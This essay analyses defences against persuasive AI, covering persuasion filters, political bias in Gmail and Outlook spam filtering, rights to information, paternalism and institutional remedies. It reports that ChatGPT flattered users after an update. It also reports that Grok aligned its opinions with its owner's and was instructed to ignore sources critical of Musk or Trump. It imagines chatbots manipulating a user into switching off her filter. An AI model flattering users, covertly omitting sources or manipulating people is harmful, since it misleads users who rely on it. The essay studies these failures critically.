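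OpenAI's tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery, and the company went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

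A filter could drift in the same way if its maker trained it on user ratings. People who want to buy something may dislike a warning about it, so training on those ratings could make the filter omit warnings when they matter most. Maynard cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. OpenAI reversed its update within days, but flattery is easy to notice. Users would take much longer to notice that a filter had stopped mentioning one company's exit charges.

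The changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were partly deliberate. According to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok in July 2025 to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then gave antisemitic replies. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive instructions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral.

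Grok 4 also deferred to its owner, which xAI said it had not wanted. When users asked Grok for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and aligned itself with that, according to a company statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

A few lines of text can therefore change how a system answers without retraining, sometimes in ways its owner did not intend. Auditors should check a filter's instructions as well as its model, and repeat the audit after every change. Publishing the instructions would help, since the Times could compare Grok's versions only because it had the old instructions.

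The ChatGPT and Grok incidents prove that such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the April update was one of the five and the only bad one, the failure rate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from below 1 percent to above 70 percent. The public record also omits failures that nobody noticed, and it covers general assistants rather than filters.

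### Compared with what?

The last reply is that people already trust AI systems, so it is unfair to compare using a filter with trusting no AI at all. OpenAI acknowledges that people have begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that many now depend on this one system for guidance.

How much this reply helps depends on what the filter replaces. If the retired woman already asks a general assistant about her savings, a filter from a different maker gives her a second opinion. If she uses the same assistant as her filter, she doesn't have to trust another company, but one bad update could affect both her advice and her protection. If she would otherwise phone her daughter, the filter may replace advice that no software update can change.

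If her only alternative to the filter is to face the sales chatbot alone, she would be relying on a system whose owner profits when she signs. To improve on that, the filter has to be disloyal less often than sales chatbots are dishonest. This is a much lower standard than certified loyalty, although nobody has measured either rate. Using the filter only with sellers, as with the word limit, would make the standard easier to meet, because dishonest persuaders are probably most common among them.

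## What existing filters show about control over information

Even an accurate filter with no hidden loyalty gives somebody control over what its users see. Email providers have had this control for decades, because their spam filters move messages into a folder people rarely open. Spam filters look for unwanted mail rather than manipulation, but they show what happens when a company filters messages from political campaigns to millions of voters.

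### Political email in the 2020 election

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) compared how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated campaign emails before the 2020 US election. The researchers opened 102 accounts, 34 with each service, and signed them up for emails from both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November.

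In the 66 accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican emails to spam, compared with 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. Outlook filtered more of the Democratic emails (95.8 percent) than the Republican ones (75.4 percent). Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

To check whether the two parties had simply written different kinds of email, the researchers paired emails that were similar in features such as length, capital letters and number of links, and separately paired emails on similar topics. The differences persisted, and Gmail's never fell below 40 points. But they couldn't match the senders' reputations, and a service may treat two similar emails differently if many people have marked one sender's earlier messages as spam. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may have learned from such choices, and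 say they have no reason to believe that the companies deliberately tried to influence voters.

In the other 36 accounts, the researchers acted as users might. Reading every email made little difference, but moving emails between folders had a large effect in Gmail.

| What the user did | Democratic emails Gmail sent to spam | Republican emails Gmail sent to spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
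| Repeatedly moved everything from the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved everything from spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Moving every email out of spam would have cut Gmail's gap in spam rates between the parties from 59 points to 5. In Outlook, doing the same lowered spam rates by only 5 points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans. Users' control therefore depended on their provider and on whether they ever opened the spam folder.

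### Neutral rules with unequal results

Spam experts blame the senders' methods. Krebs on Security (2025) reports data from spam traps, email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited messages. An email that reaches one suggests the sender bought or scraped a mailing list. In 2025, emails from the Republican fundraising platform WinRed hit one company's traps far more often than emails from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist of web domains, said he saw the same pattern in his own data and that political content played no part in his ratings.

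This could explain why Gmail filtered more Republican emails in 2025. It explains 2020 less well, because Outlook and Yahoo filtered more Democratic emails from the same campaigns. Each service identified spam differently, so a voter's choice of email provider affected which party's messages she saw.

Filtering can have large effects even if nobody intends them. The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), an opinion article, describes a study by researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama, who estimate that Republicans lost $117 million in donations during two periods of 2025 when Gmail diverted campaign emails to spam. Delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using SURBL's blocklist that September. Google disputes the study's methods, and the study doesn't establish that political bias caused the filtering. If the estimate is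 roughly right, though, a blocklist that few Gmail users have heard of substantially reduced a party's fundraising.

### Who can challenge a filter

The Republican National Committee sued Google over Gmail's spam filter in October 2022 and lost its appeal in January 2026. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), the court found that rules for common carriers, such as railways, were a poor fit for email. The committee also couldn't sue under a California civil rights law, because it sent emails to Gmail users but didn't use Gmail itself. The court warned that giving Google a duty of care here could deter useful spam filtering.

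As chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Ferguson (2025) wrote to Google's parent company that consumers have a right to hear from candidates and that partisan filtering might be illegal (*Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). Google replied that its filters apply equally to senders of every ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

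In August 2026, Google announced that it would make it easier for political campaigns to reach Gmail inboxes from 8 September, less than two months before the midterm elections. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore*, reports that candidates, parties and political committees can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they meet verification and security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3 percent.

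Google made this change after winning in court. Political pressure may have contributed, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. An official who threatens a company over what its filter blocks could gain influence over that filter, even if he says he is defending the public's right to information. The alternative is to leave the decision to the company, but the Washington Examiner opinion article *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that even legitimate filtering gives a few companies unaccountable power over political communication.

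### Social media and chatbots

The automated systems that social media companies use to remove posts make mistakes too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals the previous month may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day, so even at the lower rate, hundreds of thousands a day would have been removed by mistake. But removals affected less than 1 percent of everything people posted, so even at the higher rate, mistaken removals would have affected less than 0.2 percent. Meta published these estimates of its own while announcing looser moderation, which gave it a reason to emphasise wrongful removals.

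Chatbots also limit what people learn, by refusing questions or omitting information. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but an omission is harder to notice. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Until then, someone who asked Grok about misinformation could have received an answer with no sign that sources were missing.

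### A scam detector on the phone

Some filters give their makers much less control. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones uses an AI model on the phone to detect conversation patterns typical of fraud, such as a caller claiming to be from the user's bank and urgently asking for a transfer. The phone then sounds an alert, vibrates and displays a warning, but the user decides whether to hang up.

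When Google introduced the feature for calls, users had to switch it on, and it never ran on calls with their contacts. The phone did not save the audio or send it to Google. It also beeped during the call to let the other person know the feature was on.

This design protects privacy and leaves the decision to the user, but Google still decides which patterns count as fraud. Outsiders may also find it harder to measure the detector's mistakes if there is no central record of calls. A detector that looks only for fraud might not help the retired woman with the savings chatbot, because a real company is offering her a real savings plan. Defining the filter's target narrowly reduces her protection as well as the maker's control over what she hears.

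### The right to receive information

Filters raise different legal questions when governments run them. In *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) examine proposals to use AI against foreign campaigns that try to change a population's attitudes and behaviour. Some of the proposed systems would only monitor these campaigns. Others would label messages, send corrections, reduce the reach of false stories or, as a last resort, delete posts and ban their authors.

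Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive as well as express information and ideas, without interference by public authorities and regardless of borders. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contain similar protections. Article 10 also covers false and offensive statements, so a law that banned disinformation merely because it was untrue would violate it. Governments can restrict information only by law, where necessary in a democratic society, and for specified purposes such as national security or public health.

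Lahmann and colleagues argue that even a monitoring system affects these rights, because officials have an incentive to act on the messages it flags. They expect many false alarms and worry that officials will trust the system too much. Separating foreign campaigns from domestic debate would also be hard, since many false stories start at home before foreign governments amplify them.

They also question how much harm these campaigns do. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio recording seemed to capture a leading candidate discussing electoral fraud. Many reports treated it as decisive, but polls had found that only 18 percent of voters trusted their government, and Russian influence efforts had been going on there for years. The chatbot experiments give stronger evidence that AI can change opinions, but they don't show how much a real influence campaign achieves.

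The paper proposes that governments be allowed to intervene with AI only under a specific law and after a competent authority has declared a public crisis. It describes the existing duties of online platforms as sufficient at other times.

The retired woman's own filter would not violate these rights, because no public authority would limit what she receives. That would change if the government ran the filter or required her to use it. A private filter can limit what people learn as much as a government one, but Lahmann and colleagues distinguish the two partly because users have a contract with a private company. That contract offers little protection to users who have few alternatives or don't know what the filter removes.

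### Whoever defines manipulation

The 0.3 percent limit in Gmail's new program depends on recipients recognising emails they don't want. A persuasion filter can't rely on complaints in the same way, because people often fail to notice manipulation. Most of Sabour and colleagues' participants called their manipulative assistants helpful. A filter that learned from complaints might therefore let skilful manipulation through and block unwelcome advice, so somebody has to decide in advance what counts as manipulation.

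EU law already bans some manipulative AI. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), an EU-funded policy brief, proposes a broad definition of manipulation that includes "careless influence". This means pursuing a goal without caring whether people see the reasons behind it, while disregarding truthfulness, transparency and due care. The table applies this definition and two narrower ones to the savings chatbot's pitch.

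| Part of the pitch | False statements only | False statements and emotional pressure | Careless influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The false midnight deadline | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The question about her grandchildren | Allowed | Caught | Probably caught |
| The true statement that her savings are losing value | Allowed | Possibly caught, because it stresses a loss | Possibly caught, because the chatbot uses it only to sell |
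| Silence about the exit charge | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Only the broad definition catches the missing exit charge, but it could also lead the filter to remove the accurate point about inflation. Suppose her bank supplied the filter and openly chose the middle definition. If the filter then removed the point about inflation, she would have less reason to move her money elsewhere. The published definition could produce this result without any hidden loyalty in the filter.

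A one-sided but accurate political argument is harder to handle. In a referendum on charging drivers to enter a city centre, a campaign's chatbot might correctly say that the charge would reduce traffic, clean the air and speed up buses, but not mention night-shift workers who have no bus home. A filter that checks only for false statements would let the message through, even though its selection of facts is what makes it persuasive. Blocking the message would keep true political claims from a voter, while a filter that added the missing objection would have to choose which objections were important enough to include.

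Applying the same rule to both campaigns wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose the filter flags 10 percent of messages based on statistics and 40 percent of those based on personal stories. If the Yes campaign uses statistics in 80 percent of its messages and stories in the rest, the filter flags 16 percent of them. If the No campaign uses the reverse mix, the filter flags 34 percent. As with political email, one side could fairly complain even if nobody had designed the rule to hurt it.

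Telling the voter that the chatbot works for the Yes campaign requires much less judgment about its arguments. A disclosure like this, which also included the chatbot's instructions, halved the persuasive effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Disclosure could still be unfair if one campaign used chatbots and the other relied on human canvassers who gave no such notice.

A filter could also provide evidence and let users judge for themselves. *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?*, from the Smith School of Business, describes experiments in which more than 1,000 people judged 22 true and false news claims. Clear, relevant evidence from professional fact-checkers made them about six or seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones. Weakly related evidence made them more doubtful. The researchers suggest having a language model select the evidence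 so that the method can be used widely, but the model's maker would then influence which facts people saw.

### Choosing a filter and checking what it blocks

One proposed remedy is to let users choose their own filters. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University called for "middleware", software from independent companies that would rank, label or remove content on large platforms according to each user's preferences. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to independent labelling services and decide whether to hide the posts those services label. Similarly, one voter could choose a filter that flags only false statements, and another could choose one that also flags emotional appeals.

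Letting people choose their filter would make it harder for one company to impose its definition on everyone. But many people would keep the default, and others might choose filters that hide arguments against their own side. Middleware companies would also need income and access to private conversations. Competing filters might rely on the same supplier, as email services do when they share blocklists. Several supposedly independent filters could then block a domain at once because it was on a shared list.

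Visible logs would let users see what a filter had removed or changed and help outsiders detect unequal treatment. Iqbal and colleagues could compare the parties' spam rates because email services keep filtered messages in a folder. If a filter rewrote messages and discarded the originals, such a study would need another source for them. Few users would read the logs regularly, but a user's daughter or a consumer group could check them. Logs of private conversations would need strong protection, especially if they left the user's device.

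Appeals and explanations can help senders correct mistakes. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict it. They must state the facts behind the decision, the law or rule they applied, whether they used automation, and how to challenge the decision. All but the smallest online platforms must also offer a free internal complaints process, and they can't rely entirely on automated systems to decide complaints.

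These duties mainly protect the person who posted the content. Readers who never saw it generally don't receive an explanation. Article 17 also exempts deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, since detailed explanations could help spammers evade detection. Article 17 probably wouldn't apply to a filter on the retired woman's phone, because that filter wouldn't host the seller's content.

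The act also requires very large platforms to undergo annual independent audits, but CETEP identifies weaknesses in the first round. Auditors used different methods on different platforms, and a check at one point in time couldn't track later changes. Outside researchers have a legal right to request platform data, but approval is slow and some platforms have delayed or blocked access.

Under a similar duty, a personal filter would need to explain its edits to the woman as well as to the seller. She could receive the original message, the edited version and the reason for each change, while the seller received only enough to correct a factual mistake. She could then restore the point about inflation if the filter had wrongly removed it, even if the seller never appealed.

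## Autonomy and paternalism

If a filter shows the retired woman every edit and lets her restore the original message, she still decides what to read. A filter that decides for her raises an ethical problem even if it is accurate and loyal, because it restricts her for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism.

### What counts as paternalism

In *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with people's liberty of action for reasons that concern only their own welfare, happiness or other interests. Motorcycle helmet laws are a standard example. He doesn't count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalistic, because they only provide information that rational people would want when making a decision.

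The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, also by Dworkin, counts an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit her. Lying to her and withholding information she has a right to are clear cases of interference. Someone who doesn't know what is happening to her hasn't consented to it.

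A filter that the woman installs herself is therefore not paternalistic, at least while she still wants it. If her bank secretly switches one on only for her benefit, that filter is paternalistic. If the bank also wants to stop her moving her savings elsewhere, it can't defend the filter as purely for her own good.

Soft paternalism, a view Joel Feinberg defended, permits interference only when a person may not be choosing knowingly and voluntarily. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

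The table applies these ideas to four filters that a bank might impose on the woman for her own good.

| What the filter does | Classification |
| --- | --- |
| Adds a note about the exit charge | Not paternalism, if Dworkin is right about information |
| Holds back the contract until she has read about the exit charge, then lets her sign | Soft paternalism |
| Blocks the seller even after she has read about the charge and asked for the plan | Hard paternalism |
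| Rewrites the pitch without telling her | Goes beyond soft paternalism, because she never gets to choose for herself |

Blocking also restricts the seller. Dworkin calls a rule "impure" paternalism when it restricts some people to protect others who could have avoided the harm themselves, as a ban on making cigarettes would. He thinks such rules may need stronger reasons, since the manufacturers lose liberty without benefiting. But unlike smokers who know the risks and accept them, the woman can't accept an exit charge she has never heard of. Stopping the seller from hiding the charge is therefore closer to ordinary protection against harm by others.

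Dworkin proposes two limits on paternalistic laws. Lawmakers must use the least restrictive measure that works, and they must have strong evidence of the harm they want to prevent. He adapts a maxim from criminal law: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty."

As a rough illustration, suppose a compulsory filter had to block at least two manipulative messages for every harmless one. The classifier from the dark-pattern experiment would barely meet that standard if 36 percent of messages were manipulative. At 10 percent it would fail, because most of the messages it blocked would be harmless. Losing a message is usually much less serious than losing one's liberty, so a lower ratio might be fair. But if a note would protect the user just as well as a block, the note is preferable under the principle of least restriction.

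### Two accounts of autonomy

Whether a filter interferes with autonomy depends on what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* says autonomy concerns the "independence and authenticity" of the desires that move people to act. Philosophers disagree about which of the two matters more.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin each developed a version of the view that people are autonomous when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. On this view, a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't is not governing himself when he lights one.

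The other account emphasises independence from other people's wills. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, quote Joseph Raz's ideal that "people should make their own lives". Raz also thought that coercion and manipulation threaten autonomy, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes his account as deeply relational, meaning that a person's autonomy depends on how other people treat them. Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, goes further and defines autonomy entirely by how hard it is for others to subject a person to their wills. In his view, someone who is easy to manipulate lacks autonomy even if nobody ever tries to manipulate her.

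The two accounts can give opposite verdicts on a filter that blocks manipulation.

| Case | Endorsement on reflection | Independence from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter serves aims the woman endorses, but its maker can change the rules whenever it likes | No loss of autonomy | Some loss, because she depends on the maker's will |
| The chatbot has manipulated her into sincerely wanting the plan, and the filter now blocks the seller | Loss, because the filter frustrates a desire she endorses | Possible gain, because the desire came from the seller |

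Supporters of the endorsement account can avoid the second verdict by saying that endorsement doesn't count if manipulation produced it. Garnett's own account includes a similar condition. He says that a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit isn't subject to her will, because he endorses what she is doing. But the smoker's endorsement doesn't count if it results from someone else's earlier control over him.

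This condition is hard to apply to a filter. The woman may distrust the seller because she read a consumer magazine, and want the filter because its maker advertised it well. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, point out that one can always ask how a person came to endorse something, then how she came to hold her reasons for endorsing it, and so on. If every step had to be free of manipulation, almost nobody would act autonomously.

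Garnett's account of autonomy as independence also has a problem, because it measures something closer to resistance to control than to discernment. He counts legal protection among the things that make people autonomous, so a loyal filter could plausibly count too, even if its user never exercises any judgment. He also says that some vices, such as certain forms of arrogance, can make people more autonomous by making them harder to control.

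### The objection to substituting filters

Critics can object that when a filter decides for its user, it treats her as unable to judge and takes away the practice through which people learn to judge.

Deciding for her is risky because she has information the filter lacks. Mill argued that ordinary people understand their own circumstances far better than anyone else, so outsiders who interfere will usually do so wrongly. The woman might want her money locked away because she keeps lending it to a nephew. A filter that blocked the plan because of its exit charge would then deny her something she wanted.

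In the encyclopedia's terms, weak paternalists correct only the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, while strong paternalists also override the ends. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly asks whether people are mistaken by their own standards or by somebody else's. A filter that knows about the nephew could judge the savings plan by the woman's own standards, whereas one that came with its maker's idea of sensible saving would impose that idea on her.

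The objection that a filter treats someone as unable to judge applies even when the filter decides correctly. Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, that being able to choose is valuable regardless of how wise the choice is. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better. This argument is weaker when the choice expresses nothing about the person. Few people would feel diminished if a machine discarded fake lottery messages for them, but many would object if it screened their political reading.

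The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists the value of choice for personal development among the standard arguments against paternalism. If a filter hides every false deadline from a user, she can't practise recognising them. But seeing every message might teach her little if she never finds out which ones misled her. A filter could give her better practice by saving the blocked messages and letting her look for the trick in each before showing her what it had detected.

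### Manipulation as a wrong

Defenders of filters can reply that manipulation violates the user's autonomy, so blocking it protects that autonomy. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. It can make people pursue ends they haven't chosen or act for reasons that aren't their own. Susser and colleagues see a victim's financial loss as a consequence of this deeper harm.

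The reply is strong when a filter blocks only manipulation, but much of AI's persuasive advantage may come from facts. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the usual view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible, because it respects people's capacity to reason. A filter that blocked a true and relevant argument for being too convincing would not be protecting the user's autonomy. The missing exit charge is different, because the woman can't weigh a cost that the seller has hidden.

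The reply also counts against filters that work in secret. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulating people is harmful even when it leads them to eat better or work harder, because it leaves them unable to understand their own choices. If a filter silently rewrites the sales pitch and the woman loses interest, she may conclude that the plan never appealed to her, when in fact a machine made it less appealing. The filter may not meet their full definition of manipulation, since it may not exploit any weakness in her thinking, but it still influences her covertly.

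They also argue that people need to know who is trying to manipulate them, how, and why, not just that they are targets. This favours filters that explain what they find.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation always reduces autonomy. Patricia Greenspan discusses Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence by pretending to enjoy it. The friends aren't misled about what the work involves, and it isn't clear that he interferes with their freedom more than people normally do with each other.

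Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people question social expectations and decide how they want to live. A user named Cordula reflects on its suggestions, stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses her new life and responds well to reasons, so she would count as autonomous on standard accounts. Yet the app seems to have gained too much influence over her, and Klenk and Hancock think it has manipulated her.

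If they are right, showing that a chatbot manipulates people doesn't by itself prove that it takes away their autonomy. Defenders of filters would have to show the loss of autonomy separately, or argue that manipulation is wrong for another reason. El-Sayed and colleagues report the common view that manipulation is wrong in itself, although other moral considerations can outweigh this. Cordula's case is also a warning about filters, since she chose the app freely and approved of what it did to her.

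### Odysseus and the Sirens

Another reply is that a filter can carry out the user's own decision. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' songs would enchant him. He ordered his men to tie him to the mast and to refuse any later order to release him. They were entitled to ignore his pleas because he had wanted to guard against that change of mind.

Bovens (2025) argues in *The ethics of boost* that he still acts autonomously if he gives his spouse, who plans the family's meals, permission to steer him towards healthier food. If the retired woman thinks she is easy to persuade in the evening, she could likewise tell a filter to block sales messages after six o'clock.

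But Odysseus heard the song. The ropes limited what he could do, while his sailors rowed with wax in their ears. A filter that hides messages works like the wax. The woman could choose something closer to the ropes by having her bank wait a week before transferring more than 5,000 euros. She could then read the whole pitch, argue with it and show it to her daughter before the money moved. The story therefore supports limits on her own actions better than it supports hiding what sellers tell her.

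Consent to having messages hidden is also less specific than Odysseus's order. He knew what the danger was and roughly when it would come, but someone who tells a filter to "block manipulation" doesn't know which messages it will remove or how it will interpret the word. Dworkin describes a similar problem with consent to government. People sign something like a blank cheque instead of agreeing to each law, so he thinks the power they grant needs carefully defined limits.

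A narrower instruction, such as asking the filter to hide false deadlines, would help. The woman would then have consented to losing those messages even though she never sees them, but not clearly to losing a true deadline that the filter mistakes for a false one. She could accept such errors in advance, as a patient accepts a drug's side effects, but only if she knows roughly how common they are. She could estimate this by checking a sample of blocked messages. If she reads 50 and would have wanted to see 20 of them, her original consent is a poor guide to what she wants now.

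Cancelling the filter is a harder case, because the chatbot might tell her that the filter is hiding better interest rates and urge her to switch it off. If the filter turns off immediately, the chatbot can remove her protection by persuading her once, but if it stays on against her wishes, she has lost control of it.

A filter can't reliably distinguish a user's own change of mind from one that a persuader caused. Suppose that 100 users ask to switch off their filters, 20 because a persuader urged them to and 80 because the filters annoy them or block things they want. Refusing every request would protect the 20 but force the 80 to keep filters they don't want. Making everyone wait a week would give the 20 time to reconsider, but the 80 would have to put up with their filters for another week.

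In the political experiments, roughly a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If a chatbot moved the woman 15 points towards switching off her filter, and that effect faded at the same rate, about 5 points would remain after a month's wait. The effect would fade only if the chatbot couldn't contact her again during that month. A month is also a long time to have a filter block messages from her doctor, so she would need a quicker way to make exceptions, perhaps with the agreement of a friend she had named in advance.

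Dworkin thinks rational people might accept an enforced waiting period before a decision as grave and irreversible as suicide, but not an absolute ban. Switching off a filter is easy to reverse, so it justifies a shorter delay, though something done while the filter is off, such as signing a ten-year contract, may not be reversible. Permanent filters are much harder to defend. Mill thought people's judgment of their own interests deserved less trust when they bound themselves irrevocably before they had any experience of the result, as someone who installs a permanent filter does.

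### Relying on what others say

A third reply is that everyone depends on other people's testimony, so depending on a filter is no special loss. The woman trusts her pharmacist about drug interactions and her bank about her balance. If she checked everything herself, she would know less and have less time to act on what she knew. She can decide for herself whom to trust. Garnett similarly distinguishes following another person's wishes out of love or respect from being subject to that person's will.

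This reply works well for advisory filters. A note that the plan has an 8 percent exit charge is testimony, which she can compare with the chatbot's claims, ask for evidence of or ignore. A substituting filter removes the chatbot's claims, so she can't make that comparison. It is like a friend who takes a seller's letters out of her mailbox instead of telling her that the seller is lying.

People already let others choose what they see. Newspaper editors decide which stories to leave out, and a secretary may throw away letters that an employer never sees. These arrangements don't seem to violate anyone's autonomy as long as the employer can ask what was discarded, change the instructions or hire somebody else. A filter could meet the same standard if it had a folder of blocked messages and a working off switch. One that deletes messages without a record couldn't, because the user would have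 no way to discover that her trust was misplaced.

### Whether boosting avoids these problems

Boosting has an ethical advantage. People can refuse a boost, and Herzog and Hertwig argue that boosts encourage people to examine their choices, which nudges generally don't. A course on sales tactics, for example, doesn't hide anything from the people who take it or decide for them.

But it gives her more to do, and others may blame her if she fails. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge this danger, noting that credit card companies have promoted financial literacy lessons in schools, supposedly to help people avoid debt, and that critics see this as a way to evade regulation. Similarly, the finance company could sponsor a course on AI persuasion and then say that anyone who took it should have noticed the exit charge.

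Filters can shift blame to customers, since a seller could argue that a customer who switched off her filter had only herself to blame. Protecting her from that argument may itself require some paternalism. Dworkin's list of paternalistic rules includes one that prevents companies sued for breaking a safety law from arguing that the victim had accepted the risk.

Teachers also have to decide what people should understand. Bovens describes a graphic about breast cancer screening that uses simple counts, as advocates of boosting recommend. Among 200 unscreened women, 4 die of breast cancer. Among 200 screened women, 3 die of it, but another 3 are treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, and Bovens wonders whether it feared that fewer women would get screened. The NHS does publish the main figures in words, and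 estimates that screening saves 1,300 lives a year while about 4,000 women receive unnecessary treatment.

Bovens thinks health officials must tell the truth but may sometimes "boost a bit less to save a few more lives". Opponents of paternalism could answer that officials are steering people if they avoid the clearest presentation because it might lead to the wrong choice. Whoever writes lessons about AI persuasion makes a similar decision on people's behalf. A warning strong enough to protect people from fraudulent chatbots might also make them reject good medical advice, so the writer has to choose between those errors.

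Bovens concludes that calling a policy a boost or a nudge doesn't settle whether it is morally acceptable. He also shares the worry that measures aimed at individuals can distract from systemic reform. Offering the woman a voluntary filter that explains its decisions may respect her more than requiring her to take a course she has no time to attend.

### What most people want

Public preferences matter because a defence is paternalistic only if people don't consent to it, and people who want a defence may consent. El-Sayed and colleagues describe widespread demand for services that use persuasion to help people learn, lose weight or develop skills. Users of one sec, the app that makes people pause before opening other apps, reported greater satisfaction with their social media use. But these people chose to be persuaded or interrupted, so their approval is weak evidence of whether others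 would accept an AI that removed their messages.

Surveys can reach a wider public, but the answers may depend on the wording. More people would probably support an AI that "stops scams" than one that "hides messages before you see them", although both phrases could describe the same filter. The second phrase mentions the feature that raises the ethical problem, which is hiding messages from the user. A useful survey would also state the filter's error rate, who controls the filter and whether users can switch it off.

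Even a large majority in favor of a blocking filter would not settle whether it should be compulsory. If 80 of 100 people want one, they can each install it, and their preference gives no reason to impose it on the other 20. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes an argument that paternalism violates a right to autonomy whether or not its consequences are good overall. Anyone who accepts such a right would reject a compulsory filter even if it made most people happier.

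Switching the filter on for everyone and letting objectors opt out seems an imperfect compromise. Herzog and Hertwig point out that opting out also takes some ability and motivation, and some of the 20 might never discover that they had a filter.

A majority has a stronger claim when one rule has to cover everybody. Bovens argues that democratic control can justify measures that restrict individuals, such as seat belt laws and tobacco taxes, because a community can use them to act on its joint goals. He suggests making nudges transparent and easy to resist, to protect people who disagree. A hidden filter would be neither, even if a majority had voted for it.

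Persuasive AI could also influence the vote. If chatbots told millions of users that filters were censorship, or that only their own maker's filter was safe, a survey would partly measure how well the chatbots had persuaded people. Garnett's condition on endorsement applies here too, because approval produced by someone else's control is not evidence that people are governing themselves.

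## Institutional and collective defences

Boosts and personal filters both work on one person's side of a conversation. Laws, banks, companies and online platforms can instead limit what a persuader may do, whom it can reach, or what happens once it has convinced somebody. A bank that holds large transfers for a week protects even customers who are fully convinced. If such defences work, boosts and filters are not the only options.

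### Individual and systemic remedies

Behavioural scientists have had a similar dispute about public policy. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish policies that help individuals choose better (the i-frame) from policies that change the rules and institutions around them (the s-frame). Both had spent years working on i-frame policies and came to think this emphasis was a mistake.

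Some researchers argue that remedies aimed at individuals usually achieve little. In 126 trials by two large US "nudge units", covering 23 million people, nudges increased the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70 percent of the difference. It could also have inflated published results on boosting, which aims to strengthen people's own judgment.

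Individual remedies may also draw support away from systemic ones. In an experiment summarised by TABLE, a research platform on food systems, 70 percent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option. When they could also choose a nudge towards green energy, only 55 percent supported the tax, alone or with the nudge. In a replication, support fell from 72 to 63 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. According to Chater and Loewenstein, companies that oppose regulation have long encouraged people to focus on individual remedies. Science Friday's *Fixing Society's Toughest Problems* (2026) gives the example of alcohol advertisements that tell people to drink responsibly. A company with a persuasive chatbot could similarly tell its customers to check everything the chatbot writes.

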